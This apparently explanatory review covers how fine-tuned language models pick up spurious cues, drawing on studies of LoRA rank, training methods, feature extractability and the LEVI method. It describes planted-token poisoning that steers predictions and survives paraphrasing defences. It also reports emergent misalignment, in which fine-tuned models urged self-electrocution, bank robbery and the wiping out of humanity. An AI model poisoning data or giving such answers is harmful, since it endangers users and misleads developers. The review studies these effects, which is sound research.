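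That shortcut was easy to learn because the date perfectly predicted the label in training. In a less extreme version, the team altered only half of one class's examples but added many more tokens to each, equal to 10% of its length. They then compared accuracy on test examples altered in the same way and on clean ones. On film reviews, with a LoRA rank of 1, the gap was 20.1 percentage points for the smallest model and under 1 point for Llama 3 8B. But a larger model isn't always safer, since a 24-billion-weight Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points in a separate test.

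The paper misleadingly calls this gap "accuracy degradation". The planted tokens in the altered test still pointed to the right class, so the gap measures how much they raised accuracy. A model that already labels nearly every clean review correctly has little room to improve, so Llama may have learned to use the cue despite its small gap. Longer training did help, although the paper concludes that it doesn't solve the problem. For the smallest model at rank 1, the gap fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000.

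When the team planted one token per altered example, models with a higher LoRA rank relied on it more, but with heavy planting they relied on it less. Mateos Salles suggests that a planted token adds roughly one direction to the model's internal representation, which even a rank-1 correction can pick up, while the meaning of a review needs several. On this account, extra rank can help a model learn the content only if the cue leaves enough of the training labels unexplained. The thesis presents this explanation as consistent with the results, not as proven. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found a similar trade-off at ranks from 4 to 512. Low-rank models were harmed more by generally corrupted training data, and high-rank models were more vulnerable to planted triggers.

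Cleaning the training text is only a partial defence. In the experiments, paraphrasing the training examples with language models cut the success rate of attempts to control predictions with a planted token from 50.1% to 18.8%. It removed markup and stray punctuation well but often kept names and dates, because they look like part of the content. In setups where more than three-quarters of the planted tokens survived, 62% to 85% of the attempts still worked. This matters for medical and legal records, which are full of real names and dates.

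### Does the training method matter?

The planted tokens above were in the text a model had to classify, but a misleading pattern can also be in the answers a model learns to write. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods on data of this kind: SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. Each method was applied to chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

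The team built nine datasets covering school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints on wording. Some of the spurious patterns in them added an irrelevant feature, such as a date, to the good answers. Others narrowed the range of the data. One kept every mathematical answer between 1 and 5, so a problem about baseball cards ended by telling the model to divide the result by 20. Each pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Combining three models, three training methods, nine datasets and these two frequencies gave 162 trained models, which the team tested on a wider range of problems.

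The table shows the three models' average accuracy, in per cent, when the pattern appears in 10% and in 90% of the training examples.

| Task and pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
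| Documents: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: come from the last 70% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: are always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Instructions: obey a length limit and end sentences with a set word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
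| Instructions: avoid one word and end with another | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

DPO and KTO did better in mathematics, and SFT usually did better on documents. With more contamination, accuracy rose in 13 of the 27 comparisons, fell in 12 and stayed at zero in two, and most of the changes were small. Accuracy fell most when SFT trained mostly on examples whose right answer was "no answer". This is unsurprising, since a model that learns to give this answer will fail on questions that have a real one.

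These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they seem. The gap between methods in mathematics was already more than 20 points when only 10% of the examples had the pattern, so the pattern probably isn't its main cause. The training settings also differed. SFT used three passes through the data and a learning rate (which scales each weight change) of 0.00002, while DPO used one pass and about a seventh of that rate. DPO's accuracy on documents stayed between 28% and 31% whatever the pattern, which may mean that DPO hardly changed the models.

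The experiment included no models trained on clean data, so the results can't show how much harm the 10% contamination level did. Each combination had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance. The team also didn't test reliance on a cue directly, for example by adding and removing the date while keeping everything else the same. SFT doesn't train on the bad answers, so in its data a date is only something that answers usually contain, not a sign that an answer is right. The experiment shows that contamination can have very different effects on different tasks, but it doesn't establish which method resists shortcuts best.

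### When narrow training changes unrelated answers

A narrow dataset can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the dataset never mentions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, in which the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

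This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means harmful or deceptive in ways the model's developers did not intend. Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the request said that it was for teaching. The effect therefore depended on the combination of flawed code and a user who had not asked for flaws.

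Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can also make it give misaligned answers about others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, then asked each model 168 questions on other subjects, eight times per question. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.

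Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a rate of only 4.5% in a 32-billion-weight Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Domingues and colleagues note that the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. Two models with the same overall rate could also misbehave in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues applied their own benchmark, which has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, to eight open models and 13 datasets. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject does not fully explain the effect.

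### The persona explanation

During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, from careful doctors to internet trolls. One explanation is that fine-tuning on harmful answers makes the model more likely to write as a malicious or careless character, and that it then does so on other subjects too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues call such a character a persona in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

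An example shows how a few thousand coding answers could do this. Suppose the odds are initially 10,000 to 1 against the writer of an answer being malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to hide a flaw in the code. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 20, so after four answers they are 16 to 1 in favour of a malicious writer. If the user asked for flawed code to use in a class, a helpful programmer would write it too, and the odds would hardly change. Training adjusts weights rather than calculating these odds, but raising the probability of a malicious writer would lower the loss only when the flaws were not requested, which fits the result of the teaching control.

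Gilligan-Lee and colleagues express the wider effect as a sum over personas:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

Suppose a malicious persona gives a harmful answer to a question about boredom 80% of the time, and a helpful persona never does. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0.1% to 30%, harmful answers rise from 0.08% to 24%. On this reading, fine-tuning makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt, so harmful answers also appear on prompts very different from the training data. The persona is the incidental property, and its link with the coding task is the spurious correlation.

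Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for evidence of this inside GPT-4o. They had a model write correct and incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on them. Every incorrect set caused broad misalignment. When a user needed money quickly, one copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made it more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Artificially strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. These interventions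 are better evidence than a correlation that the feature affects behaviour. The team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with rewards for bad answers, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this account is right, the model learns the persona behind emergent misalignment during pretraining, and fine-tuning makes the model use it.

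### Other explanations

Li and colleagues argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which is stronger on prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning examples in the base model's internal representation, then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning examples tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with close to zero before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards.

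The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also compared the fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil, and found no consistent link between distance and harm in the instructed models.

These results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one persona equally for every prompt. They don't rule out a weaker version in which a persona could be more likely on prompts that resemble the training data, since the probability of a persona in the equation above depends on the prompt. Putting advice inside a function might also make it a weaker sign of a malicious writer. The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates the link somewhat, because the team reported the layer of each model where the link was strongest.

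Two studies conflict more directly over whether different datasets have the same effect inside a model. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active after training on insecure code and after training on bad advice. Li and colleagues compared the overall directions in which each kind of training shifted an Olmo model's internal activity. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. The two teams used different models and methods, so both findings could be correct.

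Another possibility is that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests. Wang and colleagues have evidence against this as a full explanation. In their experiments, a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned after SFT on incorrect answers as the ordinary version did. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the argument that being harmful in general is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than being harmful in only one field. Both this and the persona explanation could be true, since a persona is one way for a model to be harmful in general.

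Domingues and colleagues conclude that the cause "remains contested", because each explanation rests on its own mixture of models, datasets and training settings.

Incidental differences between datasets can also distort the results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful financial advice, then on sound advice, then on harmful advice again. After only 40 examples of sound advice, the model's behaviour improved sharply, and the second round of harmful advice did not undo the improvement. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the team matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so the improvement had seemed lasting because of the difference in length.

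Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and subtly incorrect health advice. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were incorrect, whereas with code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, before their tests detected any misaligned answers. But all of this data was synthetic. When the team fine-tuned on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. A hospital's own notes may therefore be less likely to cause broad misalignment than unchecked model-written answers.

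## What decides which feature the fine-tuned model uses

A fine-tuning dataset often contains several features that predict the labels. How much the fine-tuned model relies on each one seems to depend mainly on how easily the pretrained model could already pick it out, and on how many training examples contradict the misleading feature.

### Extractability and evidence

Probes are small classifiers trained to read a feature from a model's internal representation. By 2020, a probe on BERT could tell who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90% accuracy, but a fine-tuned BERT still failed McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's word-overlap test, which depends on that information. The model seemed to have the information it needed but not use it.

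*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a fine-tuned model will use the feature that is easier to extract, even if it is less reliable, unless the fine-tuning data contains enough evidence against it. The paper sorts examples into four groups by whether the target feature and the spurious feature are present. In the letterhead data, the target feature is severe illness and the spurious feature is Northgate's letterhead.

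| Group | Severe illness (target) | Northgate letterhead (spurious) | Training notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | 450 |
| Spurious only | No | Yes | 50 |
| Target only | Yes | No | 50 |
| Neither | No | No | 450 |

The 900 notes with both features or neither can't help a model choose between them, since either feature gives the right label. The spurious-only notes can help, and their share of the training data, the spurious-only rate, is 5% here. Lovering and colleagues varied this rate and left target-only examples out of training. They measured a model's reliance on the spurious feature by its error rate on new spurious-only examples.

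### Measuring extractability in bits

They measure extractability by minimum description length, or MDL. Imagine that a sender and a receiver have the same 1,000 notes, but only the sender knows which of them have a certain feature. Sending a yes or no for each note takes 1,000 bits. They can use fewer bits if both train the same classifier on the answers sent so far and use it to predict the next ones. If the classifier gave the correct answer probability p, sending that answer takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 50% and about 0.0145 bits when p is 99%. The feature's MDL is the total number of bits sent.

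If the classifier learns to spot a letterhead after 10 notes, the minimum description length (MDL) is about 24 bits. If it needs 500 notes to learn to recognise severe illness, the MDL is about 507 bits. The ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), where s is the spurious feature and t the target, is then about 0.05. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than the spurious feature.

Most probes keep the model's weights fixed, but Lovering and colleagues update all of them while training the classifier. Their measure therefore describes how quickly the model learns each feature during fine-tuning when the other feature can't help. They hypothesize that these two separate measurements predict which feature the model uses when it could use either.

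### From number sequences to pretrained models

In the first test, the team trained a small network with no pretraining to sort sequences of 10 numbers into two classes. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The team started with 200,000 examples, half with both features and half with neither, and replaced between 0% and 50% of them with examples that had only the spurious feature.

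When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.259, and a spurious-only rate of 0.001, or 200 examples in 200,000, was enough to remove the error. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of its training data. The network can detect a 2 by checking one number at a time, but detecting a match requires comparing two positions, each with 50,000 possible values.

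The MDL of the matching feature was about 398,000 bits, roughly twice the number needed to send the answers with no classifier, because the classifiers trained on the small early batches had overfitted and made confident but wrong predictions. The ratio of 0.001 therefore shouldn't be taken literally as "a thousand times harder".

The team then fine-tuned four pretrained models, along with an older kind of network built on GloVe word vectors, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They used templates to generate 20 datasets, each pairing a grammar rule with a spurious feature such as sentence length, tense or a particular word. For example, "ever" usually needs a negative word in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and has a negative word, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has a negative word but is ungrammatical.

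For each dataset, they found the lowest spurious-only rate at which the model performed almost perfectly. The first column of results below shows the rank correlation between that rate and the MDL ratio, where −1 would mean that a more extractable target always needed less evidence. The second column, from Lovering and colleagues' later summary of the work, shows the correlation between the ratio and a model's average test score, where +1 would be a perfect match.

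| Model | Correlation with evidence needed | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| Network with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

All four pretrained models follow the predicted pattern on both measures. The size of the effect is less certain, since each figure is based on 20 datasets and GPT-2 looks much more predictable on one measure than on the other. The GloVe network could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even without a competing feature, which partly explains its unclear results.

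When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the pretrained models learned the right rule even if the two features always appeared together in training. So a model fine-tuned on hospital records with no counterexamples may still avoid learning a shortcut, provided that the base model already recognises severe illness more easily than letterheads.

### Why a few counterexamples can be enough

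Tu and colleagues' experiments show that pretraining helps models generalise from counterexamples. On the word-overlap test, where guessing gives 50%, a BERT with no pretraining scored 49.9%, while the pretrained version, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 62.5%. The larger RoBERTa model, pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. All three saw the same 727 counterexamples. When the team removed these, the pretrained models fell to near-chance accuracy. Removing the same number of examples at random hardly changed accuracy, so the smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the drop.

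Pretraining didn't help with every pattern. Tu and colleagues also trained models to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Pairs that use exactly the same words usually do, but 247 of the 364,000 training pairs were exceptions. On a test made of such exceptions, such as a question asking whether all dogs are smart or some are dumb, paired with the same question with the adjectives swapped, the pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, and the version with no pretraining scored about 41%. When fine-tuned directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, models quickly reached 100% on the word-overlap test but only about 90% on the question test. The questions are longer and grammatically more complex, so the target feature is probably harder to extract, though the team did not measure this difficulty.

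Models also take longer to learn from counterexamples than from ordinary examples. BERT's in-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on the two difficult tests kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore be too early.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that puts extractability and evidence into one sum. They treat a learner as choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

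total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × average cost of a label under that rule

N is the number of training examples. A simple cue takes few bits to describe but may predict the labels less well. Suppose a rule based on the patient's condition always gives the right label but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on the letterhead. The letterhead matches 90% of the labels, so the letterhead rule needs about 0.47 additional bits per note to encode the labels. The condition rule uses fewer bits in total only after about 2,130 notes, so with 1,000 notes the letterhead rule still uses fewer. If pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs to recognise severe illness, the condition rule might take only 100 more bits to describe, and it would use fewer bits in total after about 213 notes. If the letterhead matched every label, neither rule would need additional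 bits per note, and the rule with the shorter description would use fewer bits in total however large the dataset.

The same calculation suggests that the number of counterexamples matters more than their rate. If the letterhead matched 99% of the labels, it would take about 12,400 notes for the better rule to beat the letterhead. About 124 of those notes would be counterexamples, compared with 213 when the letterhead matched 90%. That may be why a few hundred counterexamples among 393,000 sentence pairs could make such a difference to BERT.

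The theory also predicts that very large datasets can make a model rely on unreliable cues again, because enough data can justify a complicated rule. For example, a model might learn hundreds of small signs of which hospital a note came from. Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on images of handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, but not on language models. The networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted.

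### When pretraining barely taught the needed skill

A target feature may be hard to extract because the model had little practice with it during pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) studied this with RoBERTa, using fine-tuning data that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. A preliminary check showed that the models could learn the feature behind each rule separately, but they came to prefer the grammatical rule only after a large amount of pretraining.

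Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, controlled the pretraining more closely. They taught a model with about 3 million weights to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning strings, the number of b's was one more than the number of a's, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. On a string with 12 a's and 7 b's, that method gives 13 instead of 7.

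The researchers varied the share of pretraining counting examples that involved counting b's. When the share was only 0.1%, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings where the misleading pattern held, unless the researchers used a higher learning rate and left some counterexamples in the data. When the share was larger, the model learned to count b's properly even if most of the fine-tuning strings had the pattern, as long as some did not.

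Jain and colleagues then looked at how the poorly prepared model used the pattern. After they fine-tuned it at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its old ability to count a's and damaged its performance on the new task. A probe could still read the number of a's from its internal representation. Fine-tuning had apparently added a small change, which the paper calls a wrapper, that converts the output of an old skill into the answer the new task rewards.

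The "easy" feature here is a skill rather than a surface cue like a letterhead, and it is easy only because the model practised it in pretraining. Similarly, a model that knows a lot about general medicine but little about rare lung disease could reuse its general knowledge on a specialist dataset, as long as general and specialist knowledge happened to give the same answers there.

Pretraining seems to matter less when fine-tuning can teach the skill by itself. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on an unwanted variant of an artificial task in some domains and measured how much the behaviour spread to other domains, relative to the change in the trained domains. For a hard task, this ratio rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as pretraining included more of the unwanted variant. For an easy task, it stayed at roughly 0.3.

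### Reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether extractability also matters in reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing in a positive tone if the opening contained the target feature, and in a negative tone otherwise. The table shows four of the feature pairs and, for each, the spurious-only rate at which the model began to earn high rewards on spurious-only prompts.

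| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Opening word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Opening dash | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | 0% |

The results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts. The first row is less convincing, however, because the model's reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at that rate. The model had probably stopped using the target feature and started writing negative text every time, which gets a high reward on spurious-only prompts without requiring an understanding of the task.

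Results on target-only prompts were also mixed. More counterexamples helped with the film ratings but not with most of the other targets. This may be because the training data contained no target-only prompts, so a model could earn full reward by writing positive text only when both features were present. A model can learn that the spurious feature isn't sufficient without learning that it isn't necessary. In the letterhead example, a model could learn that some Northgate patients are well and still miss severely ill patients at Southgate.

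GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the researchers left out training runs that failed to earn high rewards on prompts with neither feature. Their study supports the idea that reinforcement learning also favours extractable features, but it can't show how strong the preference is in today's reasoning models.

### Giving each feature a strength

The MDL ratio compares two features at a time. Researchers have recently tried giving each feature a single strength score, similar to a chess player's rating. The difference between two features' scores then predicts which one a model will use.

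In one test, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. They then gave it Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language and ignored whether they were code. The researchers repeated this kind of test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, with no training examples in which the paired features conflicted. Feature strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted which feature the model would use in a held-out pair 92.4% of the time.

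Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language or unusual spelling, were among the strongest, while dishonesty, flattery of the user and harmful advice were among the weakest. So if safe and unsafe examples of medical advice also differ in style, a model trained to flag the unsafe ones could easily rely on style instead. The ranking was similar in four other models with up to 32 billion weights. In a 27-billion-weight model, harmfulness was a stronger feature, though the other safety-related features gained less.

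In the experiments, feature strengths measured with probes on the unchanged model matched those from fine-tuning only moderately (rank correlation 0.63), so a feature that is easy to read isn't always one that the fine-tuned model will use. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, and repeating the training could change which feature the model used. Stating the intended feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned model more likely to use it. The effect of adding counterexamples depended on their number rather than their share of the data, as the compression sum would suggest.

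These findings need to be replicated. AI tools did most of the experimental work, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the lead researcher estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account is right.

### Does the representation cause the choice?

Lovering and colleagues found a correlation, but note that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the pretrained representation shapes what fine-tuning learns, although it does not study spurious features specifically.

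They pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never showed the models the cities' coordinates. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Half the models scored 89% or more on the in-distribution test, so that test gave little indication of these results.

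Yang and Park then changed the representation directly. Supplying the true coordinates inside the model raised average accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates had no effect. Before and during fine-tuning, they also trained two poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate its outputs instead left them at around 7%. Similar transfers worked in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on questions that required combining two facts.

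Two base models can therefore look equally good and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning data. This is consistent with the work of Zhang and colleagues, who could predict emergent misalignment even from the activity of the purely pretrained model.

An easily extracted feature can also be the one that generalises. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on output from AI systems that were not in the training data. A simple probe on a model with no fine-tuning scored 0.752, where 0.5 is chance, and the fully fine-tuned detector scored 0.831, so most of the ability to handle new systems was there before fine-tuning. The probe relied on how typical the text looked to the model. Fine-tuning helped mainly on systems in the training data. But when the probe and the full model were trained on the same data, full fine-tuning did better in four of five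 model designs.

### Where the account falls short

Lovering and colleagues, like Cruz and colleagues, assume one target feature and one spurious feature. But a clinical note's letterhead, doctor's name, template and length might each weakly predict the label, and no one knows how to combine the evidence against all of them. When the feature-strength team let six features vary together instead of two, the probe results agreed less well with the fine-tuning results.

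The account also assumes that the target feature predicts the label perfectly. In practice, doctors disagree and annotators make mistakes. If 5% of the labels in the letterhead data were wrong, a true counterexample, such as a routine case from Northgate, would look much like a labelling error, and a model would tend to learn less from it.

Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how ready a model is to use a feature. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, note that ordinary probing has produced paradoxical results. They instead propose measuring how much a representation helps with a particular task, and found that fastText, a much simpler system, gave a better starting point than BERT on some tasks. Yang and Park couldn't find a measure that reliably identified their good models before fine-tuning. The top tenth of models on a probe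 included only 7 of the 15 best.

The biggest obstacle for a hospital or law firm is having to name both features before comparing them. Calculating MDL(s) also requires examples that have the spurious feature without the target. A team can't look for such notes if it has never thought of the letterhead, and once it has collected them, it can simply test the model on them.

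## When pretraining biases survive fine-tuning, and when the two sources add up

Fine-tuning can correct a misleading association only if the fine-tuning data contains relevant examples. A small dataset often has none, so an adapted model can keep a shortcut from pretraining and learn another from the new data.

### Two cues in one model

The argument is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. At each training step, a weight changes in proportion to the value of its feature. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) credits this point to Xue and colleagues (2023), who showed that a pretrained model can keep a spurious correlation even when the fine-tuning data has none. *LEVI* adds that if the fine-tuning data has a different spurious feature, the model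 will learn that one too and rely on both.

Suppose a model gives each clinical note a score, where a positive score means "severe" and a negative one means "not severe". It uses three features: the hospital named in the note, the patient's condition, and the note's template. Each feature is +1 if it points to severe and −1 if it points to not severe. After pretraining, the model's weights are 0.6 for the hospital, 0.4 for the condition and 0 for the template. The hospital weight comes from stories that mention Northgate hospital alongside grave illness. None of the fine-tuning notes names a hospital, so that feature is always 0 during fine-tuning. The condition and the template both match the label in every fine-tuning note.

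During fine-tuning, the score for each note is therefore its label, +1 or −1, multiplied by the sum of the last two weights. That sum starts at 0.4, and the squared error reaches zero when the sum is 1. Because the values of the condition and the template match each other in every note, gradient descent raises their weights equally, by 0.3 each. The final weights are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows how the model then scores a severely ill patient at a place where notes do name hospitals.

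| Hospital points to | Template points to | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Severe | 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.6 | Right |
| Not severe | Severe | −0.6 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.4 | Right |
| Severe | Not severe | 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.0 | Right |
| Not severe | Not severe | −0.6 + 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.2 | Wrong |

The model fails only when both cues mislead it, so a test that changes one cue at a time would find no errors. Both cues can easily mislead it when it moves to a new hospital, where names, templates and staff all change together. Testing pairs of cues takes much more work, since ten suspected cues can be changed singly in ten tests but form 45 pairs.

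A model that relies on two cues isn't always worse than a model that relies on one. The pretrained model in this example is wrong whenever the hospital cue misleads it. A model trained from scratch on the same notes would end with weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and would score zero whenever the template misled it. If each cue misled independently half the time, the pretrained model would be right 50% of the time. The other two models would be right 75% of the time, counting a zero score as a coin flip.

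In a five-feature example from Roh and colleagues, the fine-tuned model does do worse, with an average error of 2, compared with 1 for both the pretrained model and the one trained from scratch. But the two misleading features have the same sign in all four test cases. If the test also included the four cases where the signs differ, all three models would have an average error of 1. The harm from combining the two sources therefore depends on how often their cues fail together.

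The outcome also changes if the fine-tuning notes do name hospitals. Suppose a model uses only the hospital and the condition, with starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If both always match the label, the scores are already exact and training changes nothing. If the hospital sometimes contradicts the label, training eventually moves the weights to 0 and 1. This takes about five times as many steps when 10% of the notes are counterexamples as when 50% are, and about 50 times as many when only 1% are, so a short training run could stop long before the correction is complete.

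### Testing whether the two add up

Roh and colleagues looked for this effect in a version of the language model T5 with 60 million weights. They trained it to predict the one-to-five-star rating a person would give a film or product, mostly from ID numbers and titles. They trained the film model on five popular genres and tested it on 12 others. They trained the product model on early Amazon book ratings and tested it on later book ratings and seven other kinds of product. In a separate experiment, they used the model to predict how positive Amazon reviews were from their text.

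The table shows the root-mean-square error on the shifted data, where lower is better. In the second row, only the last layer of the pretrained model was trained.

| Method | Films, new genres | Amazon, later books | Amazon, other products | Amazon, review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.27 | 1.54 | 2.03 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained, last layer only | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
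| Trained from scratch | 1.29 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| LEVI | 1.07 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 0.69 |

Full fine-tuning was clearly worse than both alternatives only on other products. Its error there was very large, considering that a model that always answered "three stars" would have an error of at most 2. On later books, the first three methods differed by no more than the variation between training runs. On films, full fine-tuning came between the other two, and on review sentiment it was much better than both.

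The team didn't identify the cues behind the failure on other products, so the failure is only indirect evidence that two shortcuts added up. T5's knowledge of language may simply help little in predicting a rating from a customer number and a product title. The pretrained model was a good starting point for review sentiment, which depends on understanding language.

In an artificial test with controlled cues, Roh and colleagues trained a small network on data with one spurious feature, fine-tuned it on data with another, and tested it on data where neither predicted the label. It scored 68.9%, compared with 69.5% for a network trained from scratch, so the pretraining cue seems to have done little additional harm here.

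### The LEVI remedy

Roh and colleagues propose LEVI, a method that combines a large pretrained model with a small network trained from scratch on the fine-tuning data. The small network can't inherit a pretraining bias, and the large model's pretrained features don't come from the fine-tuning data. At each of several layers in the large model, LEVI joins the layer's output to the small network's output, and a small added network predicts the label from both. Training lowers the average error of these predictions. In the main experiments, the team had first fine-tuned half of the large model's layers, so the large model wasn't completely separate from the fine-tuning data.

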